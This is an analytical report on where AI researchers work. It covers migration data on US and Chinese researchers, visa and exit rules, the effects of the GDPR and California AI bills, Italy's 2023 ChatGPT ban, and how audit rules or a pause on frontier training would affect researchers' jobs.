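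Small groups also kept unfashionable ideas going. By the early 2000s most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the technique behind today's leading systems. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small programme on them, led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. It brought together scattered researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two of his doctoral students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built a neural network that won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Technology companies then rushed to hire people with the same skills.

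The neural network researchers showed that a few people can preserve a line of research, but hindsight makes this look more reliable than it was. Historians remember the group because its idea worked. Other small groups may have given up on ideas that would also have worked, and there is no record of how many. The neural network researchers were also legally free to publish, teach and run any experiments they could afford, and a modest grant was enough to pay for them. A halt to very large training runs would leave room for groups like theirs, but a ban on all research that makes AI more capable would not.

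In the AI winters, funders and companies withdrew because AI had disappointed them, so a researcher in 1990 had little reason to expect the jobs to come back. A pause would instead stop work that companies badly wanted to do, at a time when they were paying more for AI researchers than ever before. Many researchers would therefore have reason to stay close to the field and keep their skills up, provided they believed the pause would end. The loss of faith in the dominant methods of the 1980s also made room for new ones. A pause would not discredit current methods in the same way, but if it blocked large training runs, it might push researchers towards ideas they could test on small ones.

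## How do immigration and exit rules change where AI researchers work?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. A real fall of that size would soon weaken American AI research, because foreign students earn most US computing doctorates, but the figures probably exaggerate the decline. Most of the leading Chinese researchers already in the US have stayed, although a smaller share of China's best graduates now go there. American immigration policy has probably contributed to the change, but part of the decline came before the strictest rules, and jobs in China have improved.

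### An 80 per cent fall in one year

If the 2017 flow is set at 100, a fall of 89 per cent leaves 11. The flow dropped by 80 per cent in the final year, so it must have been 11 ÷ 0.2 = 55 the year before. About half of the total decline therefore happened in that final year, and the rest over the previous seven years.

The percentages may describe net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals, since that is how Stanford HAI measures mobility. US net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The chart gives no unit, but the figures are almost certainly people per month, because they are 12-month averages and each country's 2025 value is a whole number of twelfths (India's loss of 16.92, for example, is 203 twelfths). If so, the US had a net gain of about 3,900 people in the year to the 2022 peak, and only 312 in 2025.

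The table's figures for 2017 and 2024 are worked back from the 89 and 80 per cent, on the assumption that these percentages refer to this series.

| Year | Net gain to the US, people per year | Compared with 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 2,840 | 100 |
| 2022 (peak) | about 3,900 | 137 |
| 2024 | about 1,560 | 55 |
| 2025 | 312 | 11 |

By 2024, the net gain had already fallen 60 per cent from its 2022 peak. President Trump's second term began in January 2025, so its visa rules and science cuts can't explain that part of the decline. The peak may have included people whose moves the pandemic had delayed, and American technology companies laid off many staff soon afterwards.

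Net figures can also change sharply after small changes in arrivals or departures when both are large. Suppose 1,000 people arrive in one year and 800 leave, a net gain of 200. If 920 arrive the next year and 880 leave, the net gain falls by 80 per cent to 40, although arrivals fell by only 8 per cent and departures rose by only 10 per cent.

Counts of people actually moving have fallen much less. BCG, a consultancy, tracks 221 million highly skilled people. Its *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026) reports that moves between countries fell worldwide in 2025, by 12 per cent for AI specialists and 19 per cent for researchers. The number of new US doctoral students on temporary visas in science, engineering and health fell by 16 per cent that year. Arrivals in the US may have fallen by more than the world average, but the US has long been such a popular destination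 that an 80 per cent fall there would be hard to reconcile with a worldwide fall of 12 per cent.

### How the data record a move

Stanford HAI's figures come from Zeki, a data company that has identified 658,000 people in 21 countries who have contributed to AI research, datasets or models. Zeki places people by the job location on their career profile, according to Stanford HAI's appendix, and assumes that anyone with an outdated profile still lives in the last recorded place. An engineer who moved from Bangalore to Seattle in September 2025 without updating the profile would still count as living in India. Zeki's 12-month averages smooth out delays in updating profiles but can't account for moves that were never recorded.

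When people update their profiles late, the data omit both arrivals and departures, which pushes the net figure towards zero. If profiles captured 80 per cent of both in 2025, the true net gain was 390, a fall of 75 per cent from 2024. If they captured half, it was 624, a fall of 60 per cent. Late updates could explain the whole drop only if profiles missed four moves in five. The fall is therefore probably real but smaller than it appears, unless people who arrive in the US update their profiles much more slowly than people who leave.

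An earlier Zeki report suggests that its latest figures do tend to rise with later updates. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* described Zeki's 2025 finding that as many top AI people were leaving the US as arriving, but the data in the 2026 index imply a net gain of about 1,560 in 2024. The two datasets may differ, but late updates could easily have turned an apparent balance into a gain. Zeki's forecasts also call for caution, since it predicted that India would stop being a net provider of top AI talent in 2025, but India had the largest net loss of any country in the index that year.

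These figures may also leave out people who move abroad to study. Zeki determines each person's country from their jobs, so someone who arrived as a student and has never worked in another country may not count as a mover. This is a serious gap because many foreign AI researchers enter the US as students.

Zeki doesn't track people in China, so its data may also miss moves from there to the US. The index's claim that the US has more AI talent than any other country therefore doesn't account for China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an estimate by the research company Digital Science that China has more active AI researchers than the US, Britain and the rest of Europe combined.

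### Most researchers already in the US have stayed

The number of researchers in a country changes much more slowly than the yearly flow in and out. Zeki counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the US. The net gain was 1.8 per cent of that number at its 2022 peak and 0.1 per cent in 2025. If the gain stayed at its 2025 level for ten years, the US would have about 36,000 fewer AI authors and inventors than if the gain had stayed at its peak. That is a sixth of the present number, but the loss would be hard to notice in the first year or two.

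The best evidence on who leaves comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They started with 675 researchers who had papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

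These figures imply that about 2.3 per cent left each year. With only 100 people, chance could easily have moved the figure of 87 a few points either way, but a mass return to China would have been obvious.

The result is close to older estimates of the stay rate, the share of foreign-born researchers still working in a country a given number of years after training there. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* reports that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Sheehan and Zhuang counted from 2019, regardless of career stage. The researchers they tracked had also published at a leading conference by then, which probably helped them get American jobs and visas. Less successful graduates may have left more often.

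Losing a few people can still matter if they are unusually able. Of the ten who went back to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Yang started Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models are now among the best that anyone can download.

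### More of China's best graduates stay at home

The US's ability to attract new Chinese researchers has declined more than its ability to keep those it has. In Sheehan and Zhuang's data, 29 per cent of NeurIPS authors in 2019 had Chinese first degrees, and 56 per cent of those were at American institutions, or about 16 of every 100 authors overall.

By 2022, nearly half of the authors had Chinese first degrees, and American institutions employed 42 per cent of all authors. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38 per cent of top researchers at US organisations that year had graduated from Chinese universities. Together, these last two shares imply that about 16 of every 100 authors were Chinese-trained and worked at American institutions. That was only about a third of all Chinese-trained authors, down from more than half in 2019.

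The US kept its share of a growing field, while most of the additional Chinese graduates worked in China. The number of leading Chinese researchers in the US probably rose, because the conference grew quickly between 2019 and 2022.

The change has continued since then. China employed 40.6 per cent of leading AI researchers in 2025, up from 27.1 per cent three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. These figures come from a study by Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

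Between 2022 and 2025, China hardly increased its share of people entering the field. City AM cites data from The Economist showing that half of the presenters at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, while "nearly half" of authors had Chinese degrees three years earlier. The two counts use slightly different definitions of origin, but they suggest that China gained researchers mainly by keeping its graduates or attracting them back.

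Some of the American decline may reflect secrecy. Ma and Yang also used papers accepted at NeurIPS, which count only people who publish. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose important details of some of their most capable systems. If these companies also let their researchers publish fewer papers, the American total would miss some researchers who never left the country.

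### Thirty to one

The same study is the source of a widely repeated ratio. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), first published by The New York Times, reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one person in China had made the opposite journey. If the study defines origin as Sheehan and Zhuang did, by where researchers took their first degree, the ratio does not compare people by nationality, and an American who took a first degree in Beijing would count as Chinese.

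The ratio compares everyone working in each country in 2025, including people who arrived long before, so it doesn't mean that 30 people moved to the US that year for each one who left. It also can't include Chinese researchers who went home, or it would be much lower. Among Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers, ten had returned to China and 87 were still in the US, about one returnee for every nine who stayed.

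China gets experienced AI researchers from two sources. Some of its emigrants return, and a growing share of the people who might once have emigrated now stay. It attracts very few Americans.

IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) also reports Ma's finding that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the US had risen since 2022. Since the study also found more Chinese researchers staying in China, this probably means that people from China make up a larger share of the leading researchers in America, rather than that a larger share of Chinese researchers now work there. *Talent in, Talent out*, a data brief from the European think tank interface, shows a different trend in the wider AI workforce, where the share of workers who trained in China is falling across major destination countries while the share who trained in India is growing.

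### Researchers who never left

China can also build frontier AI with people who have no foreign training. The Hoover Institution (2026), working with Stanford, examined the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found career records for 271 of them, of whom 145, or 53.5 per cent, had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among all 356, the share would be between 41 per cent, if none of the 85 without records had such a background, and 65 per cent, if all of them had.

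Even so, foreign experience was common among DeepSeek's most important researchers. Of the 31 people who appeared on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The 80 authors who had been at an American institution were the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations.

In the first version of *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart found that 63 per cent of contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the US. Some may have been visiting students who always planned to return.

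The Hoover study also reports that 70.3 per cent of the DeepSeek authors who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. That figure can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers go home, because people who write papers with a Chinese company are especially likely to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is skewed too, since all 100 researchers were in the US at the start. The DeepSeek data show that China can produce leading researchers at home and win some back from abroad, but not how many stayed in America, because those who stayed mostly work for other employers.

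### The $100,000 visa fee

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 when they apply for a new H-1B visa for someone outside the US. The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates in skilled jobs. The order was to last 12 months unless the president extended it, and it did not apply to existing visas. Government guidance the following month also exempted most people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as foreign students who had just graduated from American universities.

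The fee therefore matters more to a researcher in Zurich with a job offer from Boston than to a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at MIT. It also matters more to a university, where $100,000 could be close to a year's salary, than to a frontier AI company that pays a leading researcher more than a million dollars a year. If the fee worked as its design suggests, it would push foreign researchers towards rich companies and make it harder for American universities to hire people who had trained abroad.

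There is little evidence yet of the fee's effect. The Straits Times article says that the administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, but it doesn't measure the effect. The fee applied for only about the last 14 weeks of 2025. Even if it had stopped every arrival from the first day, total arrivals for the year would have fallen by little more than a quarter. The net gain could have fallen by more than that, but the exemptions still allowed many people to take American jobs. The fee can't have caused most of the 80 per cent drop in Zeki's data.

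Figures for later years should be more informative, partly because the exemption creates a comparison group. If hiring fell sharply among foreign researchers living abroad but held up among foreign graduates of American universities, the fee would be a likely cause, because a weak job market should reduce hiring in both groups. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since some people might enroll at an American university to avoid the fee.

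Other American restrictions will also take time to show up in counts of established researchers. Experts cited by IANS warn that many people in the Carnegie China study decided years ago to study or work in America, before the recent changes to visas and research funding. Students who chose another country in 2025 may not publish at a leading conference until the end of the decade.

### The China Initiative

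The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 with the stated purpose of fighting economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors also charged a number of academics with hiding Chinese posts or funding, often in applications for federal grants. The initiative didn't create any new offence or forbid Chinese scientists to work in the US.

Sheehan and Zhuang write that the indictments frightened Chinese researchers in the US, although many of the cases later collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers and researchers also described customs officials confiscating and searching electronic devices.

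Studies have found a sharp rise in these years in the number of Chinese-origin researchers, across many disciplines, who left the US for China. The China Initiative may have caused part of the rise, but several other things changed during the same period:

- From 2018, Chinese students faced new visa restrictions and long delays in renewing their visas.
- In February 2020, the US barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China soon imposed its own limits on entry.
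- Chinese companies and universities were catching up in research, so returning no longer meant giving up work at the forefront.

Comparing Chinese researchers with Indian ones in the same departments could help separate these causes. Both groups went through the pandemic and needed visas, but only Chinese researchers faced suspicion of spying for China. But the comparison could not easily separate fear of prosecution from the growing attraction of jobs in China.

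Leading AI researchers seem to have reacted less than scientists in general. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 of them over six years that covered most of the initiative, and 87 stayed in the US. Many could change jobs without leaving the country. By 2025, 41 of the 87 worked for American companies, where they no longer had to apply for federal grants and so avoided the disclosure rules behind many of the prosecutions. Companies also paid far more, so fear did not necessarily drive most of those moves.

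The initiative could have had a larger effect on people who had not yet come to the United States. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). That was soon after the initiative began but also just before the pandemic, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Simon argues that openness has been America's main advantage and that recent policies have narrowed it.

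### China's visas, grants and exit rules

China has tried to attract foreign scientists while the US has made entry harder. In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. China also offers large research grants and, according to Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, competitive salaries and relocation packages.

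The ratio of 30 to one suggests that few Americans had gone to work on AI in China by 2025. It can't be used to judge the K visa, because researchers submitted their papers for that year's NeurIPS in the spring, months before the visa existed. Some of the grants are older than the visa, and they don't seem to have attracted many people without Chinese ties. Among American stem cell scientists, too, China appealed mainly to those in the Chinese diaspora. Language and family ties probably limit how many people any visa can attract.

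China has had more success with its own people, but its recruitment policies may explain only part of this. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma attributes the shift to both push and pull factors, and points to the "formidable" AI industry that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built. A graduate in Beijing who can join one of these companies has less reason to emigrate, even without a government grant.

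Under a law in force since 2013, China can also bar citizens from going abroad if the authorities judge that the trip could endanger national security or interests. In 2026 it introduced exit rules that cover technical staff. China's share of leading researchers had already reached 41 per cent in 2025, so the 2026 rules can't explain it.

The effect of exit rules will be hard to measure, because a researcher barred from leaving looks the same in the data as one who stays for a good job. The rules might also discourage emigrants from returning. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of founding a company in Beijing, as Yang Zhilin did, would have to consider the risk of not being able to leave again. If fewer researchers returned while jobs and pay in China kept improving, that would suggest exit rules were deterring them.

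## Has the regulation of AI changed where researchers work or what they work on?

Hardly any research has looked at whether laws on AI or data drive researchers away, and no study seems to show that one has, though companies often warn that strict rules on AI will have this effect. Regulation has probably done more to change what people work on than where they work. After the European Union's data protection law took effect, European firms patented slightly more AI methods that need little data and slightly fewer that need a lot. Data protection rules also created many jobs, but apparently few that AI researchers would have wanted.

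### What researchers say decides where they live

In autumn 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked 524 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences which factors mattered to them when they considered moving abroad (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). Respondents could choose as many factors as they liked.

| Factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
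| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family and other personal ties there | 60% |
| Easy immigration, or incentives to move | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in their present country | 24% |

AI regulation isn't in the table because the survey didn't offer it as an answer, so the results can't show where it ranks. A researcher who worried about it might have chosen "political climate" or written it in under "other". A separate question about obstacles to good AI research in the respondent's own country also left it out. University researchers were also more likely to reply than company researchers, whom rules on frontier AI would affect most.

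The EU proposed its AI Act only in 2021, so few respondents can have had such a law in mind. But the EU's data protection law had already applied for more than a year at the time of the survey, and Britain and France, both subject to it, were among the five most popular destinations. Of the respondents living elsewhere, 35 per cent thought they had more than a one-in-four chance of moving to Britain within three years. The law evidently did not make these countries unattractive, though they might have been more popular without it.

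*Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 people with AI doctorates from leading American universities, 43 of whom worked abroad. It asked those 43 to explain in their own words why they had left. Half gave family reasons, 35 per cent mentioned research opportunities abroad and 23 per cent mentioned immigration problems. AI regulation isn't among the reasons the study lists, but the US had hardly any at the time, so there was little for researchers to avoid by leaving. No newer survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly whether regulation affects where they live.

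A law could still influence these decisions through the jobs on offer. Euronews' *The AI brain drain* (2026) lists share options and access to computing power among the reasons AI researchers leave Europe for the US. If a country stopped its companies from training large models, its AI jobs would appeal less to people who want to work on such models. Those who left might then say in a survey that they moved for a better job.

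### Research topics after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. It restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, which many AI systems learn from. It also covers foreign organisations that collect data on people in the EU, so a firm can't avoid it just by moving its researchers from Paris to Boston.

Patents can show whether researchers have changed topics, even if they haven't moved. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) sorted AI methods by how much data they need and examined patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. They estimated the effect of the GDPR by comparing firms with different levels of exposure to EU markets. After the law, more exposed firms applied for more patents on data-saving methods and fewer on data-intensive ones.

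The shift was small. Gaskell's *How Has GDPR Affected AI Innovation?* quotes figures showing that, among applicants based in the EU, data-saving patents rose by 1.6 percentage points and data-intensive patents fell by 1.5 points. But the field had moved strongly towards data-intensive methods during the 2010s, so GDPR seems to have pushed European firms slightly against the trend.

Patents don't show whether individual researchers changed topic. A firm might have asked its existing staff to use different methods, hired new people, or patented different parts of the same work. The first explanation seems most likely, because the shift was small and many AI researchers can switch methods easily. Patents also provide little evidence about university research, most of which is never patented.

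Frey and colleagues also conclude that the GDPR appears to have reduced total AI patenting in the EU. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, using a difference-in-differences design to compare countries subject to the GDPR with others. According to Northeastern University, their data cover more than 550,000 AI patents from 48 countries, filed in the US between 2000 and 2019.

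The fall was larger in countries whose cultures are less comfortable with uncertainty, according to a standard set of scores. Yoon and colleagues argue that inventors react to the trouble they expect from a law as well as to the law itself. That would fit the evidence from stem cell research, but some of the culture scores are based on surveys of IBM employees from around 1970.

The evidence that the GDPR reduced total patenting is less convincing than the evidence that it shifted topics. AI boomed in the US and China in these years for reasons that had little to do with European privacy law, so Europe's slower growth relative to those countries may not be an effect of the GDPR. That boom would not so easily explain why the most exposed firms turned to methods that need less data.

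*The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with those in Canada and Israel. It found no significant effect of the GDPR on the number of patents or their topics. With only five countries, it could easily have missed a shift of one or two percentage points.

Research on investment is only indirect evidence about researchers, though people sometimes cite it as direct evidence. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) examines investment in young technology firms, and Yoon and colleagues cite later work by the same team as evidence that venture capital fell. Less venture capital probably means fewer jobs at start-ups, but the people who would have taken those jobs could have joined a large company in the same city. Frey and colleagues found that established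 companies became more dominant in AI patenting after the GDPR. The law may therefore have moved some researchers from small firms to large ones, though no one seems to have measured this.

### Moves to and from Europe

There also seems to be no study of whether the GDPR or the AI Act has made researchers leave Europe. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. It exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so it should affect university researchers less than people who build products.

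The closest evidence comes from the think tank interface, which examined the career profiles of 1.6 million AI workers worldwide. By September 2025, more of them were moving from the US to Europe than from Europe to the US, for the first time in years. The AI Act would probably have shifted the balance the other way if it had driven many people away, but American visa rules and science cuts were also encouraging people to leave the US, and the flow to Europe might have been larger without the Act.

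These figures also include many people who aren't researchers. In Germany, for example, interface counts roughly 117,000 AI workers, of whom about 17,000 develop or study advanced AI. The rest are mostly software and data professionals.

European countries under the same laws have also differed widely in how well they attract and keep technology workers. The Netherlands is becoming a leading destination for those leaving the US, and Germany now has the fifth-largest AI workforce in the world. France has struggled to keep its AI workers, and the number of visas it issued to salaried workers, including those in technology, fell by 15.9 per cent in 2025. The GDPR and the AI Act apply in all three countries, so the differences must come mainly from something else. interface points to a lack of finance in France. With other influences this strong, a modest effect of the AI Act would be hard to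 detect.

### Warnings in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI (2024) wrote to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, made a similar prediction about companies in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* warned that the cost of compliance could drive businesses out and discourage new ones.

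All of them opposed the bill, so they had a reason to stress the danger. OpenAI's letter contained no estimate of how many people would leave and no example of a similar law that had driven people away.

According to the Longterm Wiki, Wiener replied that the bill covered every company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. That is a good answer to the claim that companies would relocate, because a company that moved to Texas would still have been subject to the law unless it gave up its Californian customers. The reply is less effective against the claim that engineers would leave, since companies might have hired fewer people in California if the bill had made their work less profitable.

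Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so nobody found out which side was right. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, partly because of its universities and workforce. A company that left California would lose some of those advantages.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). There seems to be no study of whether companies or researchers have left California since then.

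Data from interface provide a baseline for such a study. In September 2025, the month Newsom signed SB 53, San Francisco had 3.34 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 2.81 in Seattle. If San Francisco's figure later fell while Seattle's did not, the law would be one possible cause, along with rents, taxes and layoffs at particular companies.

SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 would have, so even clear evidence that nobody left because of SB 53 would not show that the warnings about SB 1047 were wrong. Companies also have less reason to move to New York or Illinois, where laws similar to SB 53 take effect at the start of 2027.

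### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy briefly went further than any of these laws when its data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked access for users in the country until late April. The ban is mainly evidence about software developers who use AI, but it shows how quickly people can react to a restriction.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the ban using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days and then recovered.

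That widely quoted figure covers only software releases (finished versions that others can install), and only developers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 per cent of these developers published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered this by about 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity didn't change significantly, and neither did any measure of output among developers who listed no organisation.

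*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), the newer version of the study, supersedes the first and finds no significant overall fall in output. It uses a larger sample of more than 36,000 users, including some in Spain, and compares the four working days before the ban with the four after it. However, Italian users' chance of closing an "issue" (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4 per cent.

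Less experienced users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that took a long time to correct, or had been distracting them. ChatGPT has improved so much since 2023 that a similar ban today would probably be much more disruptive.

Italians began looking for ways around the ban within days. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose suddenly, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't see how many developers used these tools to reach ChatGPT. Many employers forbid such tools, but developers could keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

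The ban lasted only four weeks and people had many alternatives, so they had little reason to emigrate. A halt to training frontier models would be harder to get around, because a VPN gives people access to existing models but not to the computing power needed to train new ones.

### Jobs created by data protection rules

Some laws also make organisations hire people. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and by January 2020 Europe had 500,000 of them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Shortage of skilled staff in cyber security* (2020). Many of them presumably did the job alongside other work.

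The timing of job advertisements suggests that the law caused much of this demand. Fortune (2019) reported that advertisements for privacy and data protection officers rose by nearly 80 per cent in 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, after falling every year from 2014 to 2017. FutureScot's *Data protection vacancies increase by four times the UK average* reported that data protection vacancies in Britain grew by 11 per cent a month in the months before the law took effect, compared with 3 per cent for all jobs.

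The demand has lasted. IT Jobs Watch's *General Data Protection Regulation EU 2016/679 (GDPR)* (2026) counts 1,530 British advertisements for permanent jobs that mentioned the GDPR in the six months to September 2026, up from 1,014 in the same period of 2024. Some of these were probably ordinary technical jobs that listed knowledge of the law among many requirements.

Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2022) provide better evidence of cause in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*. They used more than 5,000 actions by Britain's data protection regulator to measure how exposed each industry was to enforcement. They studied what happened to cybersecurity hiring after a 2015 change that made it easier to fine firms, and after a 2018 law that greatly raised the maximum fine. Ravasan (2023) estimates that firms' investment in cybersecurity skills rose by 26 per cent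 after the first change and by up to 51 per cent after the second.

The same rules lowered the entry rate of new firms in the exposed industries by up to 1.4 percentage points and raised the closure rate by up to 0.9 points. Some of the jobs that a rule creates may therefore replace other jobs in the same industry.

Few of the jobs created by the GDPR would have suited AI researchers. The Conference Board's *US Businesses GDPR Compliance Challenge* found that most US job advertisements mentioning the law were for information security and legal posts. No study seems to have traced what the people who took these jobs did before. They probably came mostly from other legal and security work, in which case the law hardly affected the supply of AI researchers.

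### AI auditors and safety teams

Newer rules could create more direct demand for AI researchers, because some of the work requires a detailed understanding of frontier models. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

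There seems to be no systematic count of jobs in AI auditing, evaluation and safety, so it is unclear how much of the present hiring is due to regulation. AI companies employed safety researchers long before any law or agreement required it. A company could also satisfy part of the White House agreement by renaming an existing team, which would create no jobs.

Whether the new jobs draw people away from capabilities research depends largely on what the work involves. A lawyer or an accountant can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, and a security specialist can test whether an outsider could steal a model. Finding out whether a model would deceive the people supervising it takes skills much closer to those of capabilities researchers.

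Independent auditors probably can't match the pay at frontier companies, so they are more likely to hire recent graduates and people from universities and security firms than researchers from the companies they inspect. A frontier company, however, can move its own capabilities researchers to an internal safety team without cutting their pay.

Suppose audit and safety rules create 500 technical jobs, and people who would otherwise have done capabilities research fill a fifth of them. Capabilities research would lose 100 people, or 2 per cent of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. If such people filled all 500 jobs, the loss would be 10 per cent. Because frontier AI is such a small field, a few hundred jobs could affect it more than Europe's 500,000 data protection officers did.

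Over several years, some people might move the other way. A security specialist who spends two years testing frontier models learns skills that the companies building those models want. Audit rules could therefore train people for capabilities research as well as draw people out of it.

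## What would a pause do to AI researchers' jobs?

Audit rules might move a few hundred people from one kind of AI work to another. A pause could change hardly anyone's job, or the jobs of almost everyone who makes general-purpose AI more capable, depending on what it stopped. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop only their largest training runs, for six months. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in September 2026, would halt work on the most advanced systems until a new government department had written rules for it. The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would also outlaw much of the research behind such systems, possibly for decades.

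| Kind of work | Six-month halt (2023 letter) | US ban (2026 bill) | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Stops, then resumes | Stops until the department has rules, then needs a charter | Stops |
| Algorithms | Continues | Continues, unless the resulting system has a banned ability | Mostly stops for general-purpose AI |
| Chip design | Continues | Probably continues | Stops for better AI chips |
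| Running existing models | Continues | Doubtful for the most capable models | Continues under monitoring |
| Applications | Continues | Continues on permitted models | Continues, with official encouragement |
| Safety research | Continues, and may grow | Probably grows, partly inside government | Probably grows, with some topics under supervision |

### Six months without the largest training runs

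The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter in March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that they did not want to stop AI development in general, and that researchers should work on making existing systems safer and more reliable. No major company paused its training, so nobody knows what the companies' staff would have done during a pause.

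A six-month pause would probably have put few AI researchers out of work. A team that trains large models could have spent the time preparing data for the next run and testing ideas on small models. A large technology company could also have afforded to keep paying people it would soon need again. People not yet hired would have been more exposed, since a company unsure of its plans can easily postpone hiring.

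Such a halt would also have left much capabilities research untouched. Companies could have kept improving existing models through post-training, the training that follows the main run and shapes how a model behaves. Post-training and letting a model reason for longer before it answers have become more important since 2023, so a halt in 2026 that restricted only the main training run would leave even more capabilities researchers with work to do.

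### A national ban

The bill's pause would cover AI systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual calculations), according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity.

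According to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The pause would therefore stop the main work of nearly everyone who trains frontier models in the US, but not of people who train smaller models.

How long researchers were out of work would depend partly on how many of them joined the government. The department regulating AI companies would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for those companies. It probably couldn't match their pay, though a researcher whose project had just become illegal would have more reason to accept less. If the department struggled to recruit, the pause would last longer.

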